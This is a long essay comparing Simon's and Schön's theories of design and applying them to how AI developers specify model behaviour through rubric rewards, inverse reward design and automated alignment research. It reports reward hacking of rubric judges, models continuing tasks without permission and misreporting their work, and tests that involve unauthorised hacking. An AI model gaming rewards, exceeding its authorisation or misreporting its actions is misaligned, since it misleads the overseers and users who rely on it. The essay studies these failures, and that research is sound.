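Schön himself suggested dividing the two accounts by phase. In *The Design Process*, he granted that designers solve technical problems, but said they tend to do so "only in later phases", once a basic design structure has settled. The architect of the family's house might spend a month deciding that the job is about three generations living together. After that, sizing the beams and choosing a boiler are searches of the kind Simon described.

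Some theorists describe design as generating small changes and selecting the good ones. Schön thought they had mistaken how designers finish a job for how they start. He also thought that following their model from the beginning would be "a recipe for conservatism", because the designer would only ever adjust something that already existed.

The division by phase is often right as a rough description of a project, and architects rely on it when they charge for a concept stage before a technical one. But an architect may do calculations on the first morning, to find out whether the plot can carry a house, and she may change her frame in the last month. Schön said that design structures come into being "over and over again throughout the process". Suppose the architect picks a boiler in the sixth month, with every reason to believe that the design's structure is settled, and then finds that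 the flue has to pass through the bathroom in the grandmother's flat. She could move the bathroom, or she could give the flat its own heating and start to think of it as a second house. No one can be sure that the structure is settled until the work is over, so the division is little use for deciding when to stop asking what the problem is.

In *Exploring the Structure of Design Problems*, Dorst (2003) offers a better way to tell which account applies than the stage of the project. He observes that a designer following a procedure does not reinterpret the situation until the procedure ends or breaks down. An architect working through a standard heat-loss calculation is therefore doing what Simon described, whether in the first week or the last. Routine work and redesign consist largely of procedures and leave few openings for a new frame. This seems right, though someone must first decide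 that heat loss is what needs calculating.

In *The Problem of Design Problems*, Dorst also tried matching the two accounts to designers' levels of skill. He used Hubert Dreyfus's five levels of expertise, which run from the novice who follows strict rules to the expert who does the right thing immediately, without any reasoning an observer could detect. Dorst proposed that the problem-solving paradigm fits the two lowest levels, that either paradigm can describe a competent designer, and that Schön's becomes more relevant as the designer approaches expertise. But Schön's account fits the expert level less well than Dorst implied. An expert who responds instantly is showing what Schön called knowing-in-action, and reflection begins when that fails. Simon could also explain the instant response by stored patterns like those of chess masters.

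### Hard requirements and open ones

Dorst's main proposal applies the two accounts to different parts of a design problem rather than to different stages of a project. Hard requirements determine one part, and the designer has to identify and accept them. A much larger part is underdetermined, meaning that the requirements leave it open to interpretation. There the designer makes proposals, each of which is both a possible solution and a possible reading of the problem. The rest is undetermined. The designer follows her own taste and also sets the standard by which people will judge the result, though she may still have to defend it. Dorst thought that Simon's problem-solving paradigm describes the gathering of hard requirements very well, and that Schön's paradigm suits the more open parts.

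In the family's house, the plot boundary and the strength of timber are fixed. What it means for the grandmother to live "with" the family is open to interpretation, and the shape of the door handles is probably up to the architect.

Dorst gives two reasons why the middle part is so large. First, no list of needs can be complete enough to fix a form. Second, needs and forms belong to what he calls different conceptual worlds. For example, "independence" cannot be measured on a floor plan, so somebody has to decide that a front door would count as independence and a larger bedroom would not.

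A real brief is difficult to sort into these parts because whether a requirement is hard depends partly on the frame. Simon's architects inflated the budget, which seems to be a hard requirement, before they took it seriously, and Quist set aside the contours that Petra had treated as fixed. A designer therefore can't do all the sorting first and choose the matching account afterwards. Dorst more or less concedes this when he says that the choice between the two kinds of interpretation "ultimately rests with the designer".

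He also noticed that once a designer has negotiated requirements with other people and they have agreed, everyone treats her decisions as facts. The architect may have thought up the rule that the grandmother's bedroom must be level with the kitchen, but once the family has signed a brief that contains it, the builder has no more say over it than over the slope. Someone who joined the project then would see a problem that looked well structured, and could easily conclude that it had been so from the start.

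### Two theories of knowledge

Dorst called his own compromise of using both descriptions "not really satisfactory", because it made design look like a split activity and did not explain how the two halves were connected. He traced the difficulty to the theories of knowledge behind the descriptions. He argued that the problem-solving paradigm, with its objective world, is positivist, while the reflective paradigm is phenomenological. In the phenomenological view, what people perceive changes them, so nobody can cleanly separate a person from what she knows. Philosophers have tried for centuries to reconcile the two positions, but Dorst thought no attempt had won general acceptance.

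Dorst saw some hope of reconciling the two accounts in the work of the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who held that all interpretation both reveals what a thing "already points to" and gives the thing a value. When an architect notices from a drawing that the bedroom is two flights below the kitchen, she sees a fact that anyone could check. When she decides that the stairs matter more than the view, she gives that fact a value. Dorst suggested that the first kind of interpretation dominates in some activities and the second in others. This still assigns each account to a different part of design, but it better explains why the same designer does both parts.

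If the two theories of knowledge were incompatible, nobody could accept both as the whole truth about design, but an architect could still use both descriptions. She can rely on a table of heat losses and then rethink the whole house without settling what knowledge is.

The labels are also less secure than Dorst suggested. There is good reason to connect Simon with positivism, since he started from its twentieth-century form in *Administrative Behavior* (1947) and sharply separated judgements of fact from judgements of value. But the structure of his architect's problem depends partly on what she knows, so she does not simply find the problem in an objective world. *The Two Paradigms of Software Design* (2013) instead attributes empiricism to Schön, on the grounds that his designers develop the problem and the solution together rather than deducing a solution from a specification. Historians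 of philosophy usually count positivism as a kind of empiricism, so much the same label goes to Simon in one classification and to Schön in the other. Simon and Schön do contradict each other on the narrower question of whether a designer's new criterion was already among the things she valued.

By 2006 Dorst wanted to drop the phrase "design problem", at least for a while. An empirical study he had done with the design researcher Nigel Cross suggested that designers develop the problem and the solution together, and that both stay unstable until the designer finds a pair that match. If so, there may never be a moment when anyone could identify the problem. He proposed describing designers as facing paradoxes, meaning sets of claims that are each valid but cannot be combined as they stand. One of his examples is an immovable product that has to be there at one moment and take up no space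 at another. A family faces a similar paradox if the grandmother should be close enough to call for help but far enough away to be left in peace.

In Dorst's proposal, each claim comes from a "discourse", the established way of thinking in a field such as ergonomics or aesthetics, or among a group of people with a stake in the result. The designer has to step outside these discourses to find an answer that counts as a solution in all of them. Dorst added that the discourses hardly change during a project, which brings him closer to Simon than he seems to have intended. If every discourse keeps its standards throughout, the designer is looking for something that passes several existing tests at once, however much imagination that takes.

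### A film or a party

Armand Hatchuel, a French management researcher, kept all of Simon's account of problem-solving and argued that it describes one part of design. In *Towards Design Theory and Expandable Rationality* (2001), he treated Simon's work as an unfinished programme. In his example, as Dorst retells it, a group of friends meeting on a Saturday night have a problem to solve if they are looking for a good film in town, but something to design if they decide to have a party.

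Hatchuel compared friends choosing a film at the cinema with friends planning a party. The first group only has to find a film on the cinemas' list that nobody objects to. Friends planning a party have to come up with the options themselves, such as cooking, dancing or taking a speaker down to the river, and their idea of a party expands as they talk. They also need what Hatchuel called learning devices, which are experiments or simulations that help them work out what they have to learn. For example, they might play music in the garden to see whether the neighbours complain. Because nobody has settled who pays or who may be invited, they have to invent a way of deciding as well. Hatchuel concluded that design includes problem solving but cannot be reduced to it.

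The contrast between choosing a film and planning a party is less clean than the example suggests. If one of the friends proposes staying in, choosing a film becomes as open as planning a party, and another group may hold the same party every month with the same playlist. The difference lies in how the friends treat the evening, and Simon could call that a difference of degree. His account can also accommodate two of Hatchuel's three features. The robot in his 1973 paper learns about its surroundings by acting in them, and the Admiralty's departments settled their disagreements in conferences, although those conferences predated the idea of the ship.

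Simon's account has more difficulty explaining a concept that expands during design. Suppose the friends end up helping a neighbour carry a piano upstairs, she plays it until two in the morning, and they all agree it was the best party of the year. They did not find it by checking candidates against what they had meant by "party" at eight o'clock, because that idea would have ruled it out. Simon might say that "party" was an open constraint, like Reitman's fugue, to which the friends added detail as they went along. But adding detail narrows what will count as a party, so it does not explain why they accepted something they would have excluded at first. Hatchuel later developed this idea with Benoit Weil into C-K theory, in which design starts from a concept whose possibility designers can neither confirm nor rule out from what they know.

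Simon's position leaves no room for an extra ingredient of this kind. Visser calls it the "nothing special" position, a phrase Simon himself used about scientific thinking. She thinks design is certainly problem solving in a formal sense, because designers can seldom recall a ready-made procedure for getting from the specifications to a result. In that sense the party is also a problem. So Hatchuel and Visser differ mainly over how much the word "problem" covers, and one can accept both his example and her definition. His proposal works better than the divisions by phase and by part, because it doesn't require deciding in advance where problem solving stops. But it still doesn't explain why the friends accept the expanded idea.

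### Practical reason and seeing-as

*Where Schön and Simon agree* (2022), an article in *Design Studies*, argues that both men shared an underlying belief in a kind of rationality distinct from science, which relies on universal truths. Aristotle divided the reasoning part of the soul in two. One part contemplates things that could not be otherwise, such as the truths of geometry, and the other, which he called calculative, deliberates about things that could. A house could have been different, so designing one uses the calculative part. According to the article, Simon and Schön both rely on this practical reason and think it can reach truths that people can know and share, even though it deals with the contingent details of particular situations.

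There is good evidence for this agreement. Simon separated design from natural science on just these grounds. Although Schön criticized Simon, he wrote that Simon had done "a great deal to lay the groundwork" for the theory of professional knowledge that Schön himself wanted. He objected only to how Simon defined a science of design.

But this common ground has little bearing on the dispute. Aristotle also said that a doctor takes healing as a given end and deliberates only about how to achieve it. That is very close to technical rationality, and Schön's ophthalmologist is a counterexample, since the end he was given did not settle what he should aim for. Some modern readers of Aristotle reply that deliberation can include working out what healing would mean in a particular case. If they are right, two people can both accept practical reason and still disagree, as Simon and Schön did, about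 where the standards for working this out come from.

The article leaves one difference between the two accounts unresolved. Simon does not explain how people identify their changing goals, even in his comparison with oil painting, whereas Schön, according to the article, attributes this to a distinctly human power to "see-as".

In one experiment, Schön gave experienced architects the outline of a building, a 14-sided figure with its doors marked, and asked them to design a library to fit it. One saw two L-shapes back to back, and another saw three pods around a middle. A third focused on the entrances, which were simple at the ends and complicated in the centre. Schön and Wiggins make the general point in *Kinds of Seeing in Designing* that a designer who sees something also constructs its meaning.

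The way people see a situation can give them a goal. If an architect sees a library as three pods around a middle, she has to make something of the middle, and she will consider the design a failure if nothing there is worth walking to. If she sees it as two Ls, she worries instead about how they join. Schön's metaphor of services as a broken bowl similarly suggests the goal of putting them back together.

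Seeing-as therefore explains more than Simon's remark about the painter does, because it accounts for how a designer comes to notice a goal and have reasons to care about it. It does not explain why she adopts the goal, since she can see the outline as three pods and still decide that she would rather have two Ls. Simon could also reply that the planner already had a preference for whole bowls and only applied it to something new. If all seeing-as is like that, it is a form of recognition, and the goals it supplies were already in memory.

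### Choosing a plan and choosing a frame

Schön's wording suggests how the two accounts might be reconciled. *Designing as Construction of Representations* (2007) quotes him as writing in 1992 that the designer constructs a design world and, within it, "sets the dimensions of his/her problem space". "Problem space" is Simon's term, and Schön placed it inside the world that the designer has constructed.

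A little notation makes the arrangement easier to test. Say that a frame f supplies a set of options X_f, a criterion u_f for scoring them, and a standard a_f that a good enough option must reach. The designer then has an inner step and an outer step:

- inner step: find an option x in X_f for which u_f(x) ≥ a_f
- outer step: look at the result, and keep f or replace it with another frame

The inner step is satisficing, which Schön accepted for problems whose structure has settled. The dispute is about the outer one.

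Suppose the architect gives each house a mark out of ten for how well it suits the slope, and another for how much independence it allows the grandmother. In the hillside frame, the options are stepped plans and the only criterion is the slope mark. In the three-generations frame, the options include separate flats and the criterion is the independence mark. The standard in both frames is 7.

| | Stepped house | House with a separate flat |
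|---|---|---|
| Slope | 8 | 5 |
| Independence | 2 | 8 |
| Slope + independence | 10 | 13 |
| 3 × slope + independence | 26 | 23 |
| Slope + 2 × independence | 12 | 21 |

Each house meets its own frame's criterion and fails the other's, so the architect cannot use either criterion to choose between the frames. The hillside search also succeeded. If no stepped plan had reached 7, she could have kept looking or lowered the standard, which are Simon's usual remedies. Since one did, her reason for changing frames had to be something the score left out, namely the two flights of stairs.

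To compare the houses, the architect needs a further criterion, V, that covers both. Suppose the family has always cared equally about the slope and the grandmother's independence, whether or not anyone had said so. V is then the sum of the two marks, and the separate flat wins by 13 to 10. The architect can try out frames as she tried out plans. She generates a frame, finds a house that satisfies it, checks the house against V, and tries another frame if the house falls short. This is still search, but over pairs of frames and houses instead of houses alone. Frames are useful for organising a large search, and Simon's account covers everything she does.

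Now suppose that the family loved the plot and, before seeing any drawings, would have given the slope three times the weight of independence. With those weights, the stepped house scores higher, 26 to 23. Then the architect draws the grandmother's front door. After talking about it for a week, the family give independence twice the weight of the slope, which puts the flat ahead, 21 to 12. Changing the frame was a mistake by the old weights but an improvement by the new ones, and the table can't settle which weights to use. Schön's point still holds in this case, because the family revised their criterion for choosing between frames after seeing what a frame produced.

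A defender of Simon can reply that the family may have had a deeper standard, such as what they would want after thinking it all through, and that the new weights match it better than the old ones did. If that standard was fixed, they were learning what they wanted, and the whole episode was a search. Schön's defender will ask whether the deeper standard can change too. This exchange can continue indefinitely, because someone can always invent a fixed criterion afterwards that ranks the family's choice highest, but such a criterion explains nothing. The claim that V was fixed is informative only if someone could in principle have used V to predict, before the drawings existed, which house the family would prefer.

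The earlier proposals look more limited in these terms. Schön's phases mean that the architect stops replacing frames at some stage. Dorst's hard requirements are tests that stay in every criterion she adopts, such as whether the house will stand up. Both may well be true of a given house, but neither accounts for a change in V. Hatchuel's expansion changes both the options and the test for them, so it does describe the outer step, but it doesn't explain what makes one expansion better than another. Seeing-as can produce a new frame and its criterion, but the family still have to decide whether to accept the frame.

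The sketch also separates two claims that Simon and Schön tended to treat as one. A program could follow a fixed rule for adjusting V after each result, using only memory and comparison. Simon would then be right that changing one's aims needs no new kind of mechanism. Schön would also be right, because the program would have no fixed test of success and nobody could have written one at the start. Keeping the claims apart preserves most of what each man cared about, since Simon wanted to show that a machine could in principle do what the architect does, and Schön wanted to show that nobody can specify her ends in advance.

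A family can have good or bad reasons for changing the weights it gives its criteria. They might ask whether they would feel the same in a month, or whether the front door looks attractive only because the architect draws well. They might also ask the grandmother, who could tell them that she never wanted to live apart from anyone and would put up with the stairs.

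## Deciding what an AI system should do as search for a solution

Training a chatbot looks like the inner step without the outer one. A person supplies a criterion, and a computer searches for behaviour that scores well on it. Simon's account may even fit this work better than it fits architecture. He had to imagine what went on in the architect's memory, whereas developers can record every answer a program produces and its score.

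### Training as generate-and-test

Developers usually start with a language model already trained on a large amount of text. They then adjust it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a high score, called the reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical procedure. For each of thousands of medical and scientific questions, the model wrote 16 answers, a second language model scored them, and the training program made answers like the better ones more probable.

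This is generate-and-test, and Simon's terms apply easily. The reward is the criterion, the ways the model could behave are the problem space, and each adjustment to the model is a move. Nobody has to list the possible answers beforehand, because the model produces them as it goes. The main difference from Simon's examples is that testing also improves the generator. The cook who tried two diets was no better at thinking of diets afterwards, but a model that has practised on thousands of questions writes better first attempts.

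Developers also satisfice, stopping after a set amount of training or when the score levels off, without showing that no better behaviour exists. They often keep the search close to the original model too. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026), the training program usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving too far from that model.

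Search works very well for maths problems with known answers and programming tasks that come with tests, because a machine can check each attempt. But there is no known answer to how hard a chatbot should press a user who is mistaken about a medicine.

### Scoring by written rubric

For such questions, researchers increasingly use a rubric, a written list of criteria with a weight for each. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes rubrics as a way of extending reinforcement learning to tasks that have no checkable answer. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

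reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. A maths problem is the special case where the only criterion is whether the answer is correct.

In the study by Gunjal and colleagues, each question had its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. One version of their method gave 1.0 to essential criteria, 0.7 to important ones, 0.3 to optional ones and 0.9 to avoiding a likely mistake. Suppose a user says she has been taking more paracetamol than the packet allows, because the normal dose did nothing. A short rubric with those weights might score two answers like this:

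| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that too much can damage the liver | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Asks how much she has taken | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Mentions cold remedies that also contain paracetamol | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids telling her not to worry | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66 | 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66 |

Language models now write many of these rubrics too. Gunjal and colleagues had a model write each rubric from a reference answer. Training with these rubrics gave a score of 35.9% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with scoring criteria written by doctors, compared with 34.8% for rubrics written by people. When the model wrote rubrics without the reference answers, the score fell to 32.0%. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", also did worse than rubrics made for each question.

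This arrangement resembles Simon's account of design, in which the architect also works out the requirements for each part only when she gets to it. Shan and Shao describe something similar. They treat a developer's general principles, often called a constitution, as a prior distribution over criteria, and a rubric as the result of applying those principles to a particular question.

The method seems to work. Its best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a model trained with a judge that gave each answer a mark out of ten. HealthBench scores answers by rubric, which may favour a model trained with rubrics, but the method also produced a gain of up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test.

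### When the rubric leaves something out

Answers A and B earn the same reward, although B never warns the user about her liver. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this weakness of weighted sums. An answer that misses a critical criterion can recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones, and the system will learn to give such answers if they are easier to produce. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score while getting worse at what the score was supposed to measure. One remedy is to group criteria so that an answer earns credit for a group only by meeting every criterion in it.

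Regrouping the criteria helps only if somebody has written them down. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated mistakes in applying a rubric from faults in the rubric itself. They trained a small language model on medical and science questions and had three stronger models from different companies check the results. When a weak judge supplied the reward, the model increasingly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. The share of newly earned medical credits that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

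Using a better judge did not fix the rubric's flaws. On the medical questions, the checkers preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. Training had made the answers more complete but much longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead someone.

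Accuracy and brevity were mostly dormant criteria here, since anyone would have accepted them if asked. Mahmoud and colleagues were careful about the explanation because their checkers were language models, which may share the judges' blind spots, and because they did not test whether changing the balance of the weights would have prevented the decline.

Others have tried to repair the rubrics or change how training uses them. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to find and fix defects before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each step so that the model cannot tailor its answers to one fixed list, but this cannot add a criterion that nobody wrote. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors, while preserving what the original rubric was meant to require. This assumes that the rubric had a purpose beyond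 its wording, and that somebody could work it out from the wording and the circumstances.

### Treating the stated goal as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) had already turned that assumption into a method. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, is programming a robot, Rob, to reach a target. She expects Rob to meet grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward that favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. Then somebody sends Rob to a place with lava. Alice's reward doesn't account for lava, so if Rob takes it literally and the shortest route crosses the lava, Rob will drive into it.

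Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that Rob should treat the reward Alice wrote as evidence about the reward she intended. Let w be the weights she really gives to features such as grass and lava. By Bayes' rule, a standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence:

P(w | stated w, training setting) ∝ P(stated w | w, training setting) × P(w)

The last term is what Rob believes before reading Alice's reward. The term before it is the probability that she would have written that reward if w were what she wanted. The method assumes that she is fairly good at her job, so she is more likely to write a reward that produces behaviour she values in the setting she has in mind. The probability is proportional to exp(β × value), where value is how good that behaviour is by her true weights and β measures her competence.

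Suppose Alice can choose between only two rewards, one that penalises grass and one that ignores it. In the training setting, the first sends Rob along a path and the second sends it across a lawn. If she values the path 2 points more than the lawn and β is 1, she will write the first reward with probability e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88. If she prefers the lawn by 2 points, the probability is 0.12. Rob initially assigns equal probability to the two preferences. After reading a reward that penalises grass, it assigns a probability of 0.88 to Alice preferring the path.

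Lava is different because the training setting has none. Alice would have been equally likely to write this reward whether she feared lava, liked it or didn't care. Her reward therefore doesn't change Rob's beliefs about lava.

Rob still has to decide what to do about its uncertainty. Suppose it thinks a square of lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, and each step subtracts 1. A short route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, so it could be worth −14, −4 or +6. A detour takes eight steps and is worth −8 whatever Alice thinks of lava. The short route is better on average, at −4, so a robot that maximised the average would take it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot choose the route with the best worst case, so it would take the detour, because −8 is better than −14.

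In simulations, robots that planned this way drove into lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. This was true even when the robots had no lava detector, only 50 numerical readings from each square. The method worked less well when Alice's reward relied on software that sorted every square into one of the three familiar types of terrain. Rob then had to use a weighted sum of the raw readings to explain behaviour based on those labels, which is harder than explaining behaviour based on such a sum.

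The drawback of this caution is that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid unexpected benefits, such as a pot of gold. The method also protects mainly against omissions that did no harm in the training setting, but the software-generated medical rubrics were faulty on the very questions they were written for. A program that treated those rubrics as the work of a competent designer might infer from the lack of penalties for long answers that nobody minded them.

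Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected robots to eventually ask the designer about anything they were unsure of, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed the method in that direction. Researchers have also applied this caution to language models. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) lower the reward for an answer when the reward it deserves is uncertain. If an answer is equally likely to deserve 0 or 4, the average is 2, but their formula gives about 0.7 when its parameter β is 1. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar penalty when a program has to pick one of several answers it has written.

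*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that training a model conservatively at first can worsen reward hacking when the model later learns from new attempts.

### Whether the structure is still given

Rob is uncertain how much Alice cares about each feature, but takes the list of features as given. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that the method could not work well unless Rob gave some probability to a reward close to the true one. For example, if Rob described terrain only by its amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighting of the three colours would express what Alice wanted.

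Later work has often kept this limit. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, the stated reward is a function of "pre-specified features". *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) has a robot ask people about features that their instructions left unclear, but assumes that it already has a set of candidate features. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects more broadly that methods of this kind represent uncertainty about a person's goals only within a set of possible actions and situations that somebody has already fixed.

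Rob's designers supply the options, the description of the situation and the components of the criteria, so the problem partly has the given structure that Schön objected to.

But a robot can acquire new features. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that people correct by hand. If none of its features can explain a correction, it asks the person to teach it the missing one. She might move the arm from right beside a laptop to further away, so that it learns to represent distance from the laptop. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) treats any finite list of features as a shortened version of an infinite one, so teaching the robot a new feature makes the list longer but never complete. In 1973 Simon described a robot that kept revising its model of the world, and he could fairly have called learning new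 features the same process. Developers of language models have even more freedom, since a rubric can include anything someone can put into words.

Rob's calculation also assumes that Alice's true weights were fixed before Rob did anything, and this assumption is harder to remove. The weights correspond to the criterion V in the example of the family's house, on the reading in which V never changed. If Alice watches Rob work and comes to care about something new, the formula can't represent the change. Rob will treat her next instruction as better evidence of what she wanted all along.

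The assumption is reasonable for lava. Alice never wanted her robot to melt, and she would have said so if anyone had asked. Developers have many similar aims. For example, they don't want a chatbot to invent a medical source or follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in a document. When people's aims are this stable, assuming a fixed goal does no harm, and Schön's objection matters little in practice.

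### Search once somebody has named the problem

Computers can search very well for ways to meet aims like these. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) examined whether AI systems could find training methods that correct other models' bad behaviour. The study came largely from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It covered ten failures, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy, which it defined as giving in to a user's stated belief instead of sticking to the truth.

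For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper explaining it before seeing any results. Another program checked the code for cheating, and the method then had about 30 minutes to train a small model. A separate evaluator scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and the copies shared their results before trying again.

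The scoring avoided the weakness of the paracetamol rubric. The evaluator measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score each method closed, then combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean. A method that closed half the gap on three benchmarks and none on a fourth would have an ordinary average of 0.375 but a geometric mean of 0. The evaluator also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

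The automated researchers improved on all ten failures. The leading method for each one also beat the original model on a benchmark the researchers had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times the size, and reduced the bad behaviour in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke it.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research, who had up to eight hours for each. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reported that the automated researchers had closed 85% of the gap and the people 20%. But the people could not see how their ideas performed and try again, while the automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore treated the result "less as a direct comparison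 than as evidence for a division of labor" in which people choose or build the benchmarks, automated researchers look for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

This is very close to the division that technical rationality recommends, in which people set the ends and machines find the means. The study is good evidence that this division can work for failures that people have already described and learned to measure. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an earlier Anthropic project that also reduced several known failures with very little human help.

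The study shows how much depends on the people who choose the benchmarks. When the automated researchers worked towards only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to others. Chen and colleagues also noted that the automated researchers would have no target to work towards for a failure without benchmarks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that on tasks where people cannot easily judge the results, automated research could contain serious errors that nobody notices, leaving developers wrongly confident that a system is safe. Simon made much the same point about an architect, whose house can pass every test she remembers to apply and still have faults she missed.

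### What fixed criteria are good for

Even incomplete criteria are useful if people choose them before seeing the results. People can then compare systems, because each has been given the same test. The criteria also make somebody answerable for the standard and give developers a reason to stop when they would rather carry on.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month, because in internal tests the model had sometimes continued a task without asking permission and had not always told users accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

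The comparison with the previous version was important because a tester who finds that a model sometimes misreports its work learns little until she knows how often other models do so. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reported Jain as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. OpenAI could therefore see that the model had got worse in some respect, and it planned to find out why.

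The new model was, however, less likely to give up on a difficult task, a fault that OpenAI calls laziness. If OpenAI had added all the scores together, this gain might have offset the worse behaviour, as the easy criteria offset the missing warning about paracetamol. A minimum standard for staying within authorised limits prevents that, because persistence cannot compensate for failing it.

The press reports do not show how firmly OpenAI had set its standard beforehand. Jain spoke of a trade-off, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that OpenAI still struggled to balance persistence against staying within limits. The officers who designed the battleship had the same difficulty balancing speed against armour. The reports also do not name the two evaluations, so outsiders cannot check the decision or judge whether the standard was right. The criteria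 made people accountable mainly within the company.

Fixed criteria can stop a release only if somebody has thought of the right ones. In September 2026 Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had not revealed how badly some of its models could behave. It learned this from a series of cybersecurity incidents, and has since added tests aimed at that behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model can complete only by attacking targets it has no permission to attack.

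## Deciding what an AI system should do as framing a problem

Anthropic added its new hacking exercise only after its models had misbehaved, as Schön's account would lead one to expect. A company starts with a general aim, such as a helpful chatbot or better sales leads, and somebody has to turn it into a reward that a computer can calculate. Whoever does this decides which features of the situation will count, and so sets a problem in Schön's sense. Training a model is then a move, and the model's behaviour is the back-talk. The search for a high-scoring model may work perfectly and the developers may still dislike the result, for reasons they could not have written down beforehand and that the score therefore does not measure.

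This is a strong case if developers work out their aims this way. Two studies that predate today's models followed people as they tried to say what they wanted a computer to do.

### How a sales lead became a credit score

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe a project at a company they call CarCorp. One of them worked as a data scientist at CarCorp's parent company for six months in 2017. CarCorp collected the details of people who wanted a car loan but had bad credit or little credit history, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. A project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

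People at CarCorp disagreed about what made a good lead. Some judged a lead by the person's salary, others by whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a good lead was someone the dealer would probably finance. The data scientists therefore had to match each person with the dealer most likely to lend to them.

The team couldn't do it because few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved. Credit scores looked like a reasonable substitute, but CarCorp had them for only about 10% of its leads, and only as ranges, which differed between suppliers. The business analysts pointed out that people with scores above 500 had a much better chance of getting a loan. The team redefined a good lead as a person with a score above 500, and the task became predicting whether each person's score was above that threshold.

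Many of the leads fell between 476 and 525, on either side of the cutoff, and the best models did little better than chance. Free tax data did not help. The team would have had to buy commercial credit data to find out whether it helped, and decided not to. Two months later the company halted the project. One analyst explained that people have good credit for one reason and bad credit for thousands. By then he was explaining why credit scores are hard to predict, but the company's original goal was to keep its dealers happy.

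The two versions of the task would have treated borrowers differently. Suppose a woman has a score of 480, and one dealer has often lent to people like her. Matching would send her details to that dealer, while the 500 rule would discard them. Now suppose a man has a score of 530 but resembles nobody the dealers have financed, perhaps because the dealers are prejudiced. Matching might rank him low with every dealer, while the 500 rule would pass him on. Passi and Barocas did not think either version was obviously fairer. They reported that the team never explicitly debated the ethics of the system, and that cost and the available data shaped the task far more than ethics did.

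Simon could call most of this a search. Throughout the project, CarCorp wanted to keep its dealers, and the team tried one stand-in for that aim after another. Nothing in the study suggests that anyone there came to value something new. However, decisions that looked technical changed whose details would reach a dealer. The case therefore supports Schön's claim that setting a problem involves choosing what matters, but gives little support to his claim that people discover their values by designing. It is also a single project. Passi and Barocas picked it because the work of formulating the problem was especially visible in it, though they saw similar things in other projects.

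*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) treats the choice of what to predict as a decision that affects fairness and suggests testing whether the chosen target also predicts related outcomes. CarCorp could have checked whether people with scores above 500 got more loans. That would expose a poor stand-in for getting a loan, but it would not tell the company whether it should have been predicting something else, such as whether the borrower could afford the car.

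### Finding criteria by grading

CarCorp's team changed its target because it lacked data. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed developers changing their criteria because of the answers they saw from a language model. Nine developers used a tool called EvalGen to evaluate the model, which picked out names, such as those of companies, from 100 tweets. EvalGen suggested criteria, had the developers mark sample answers as good or bad, and then looked for automatic checks that agreed with their marks.

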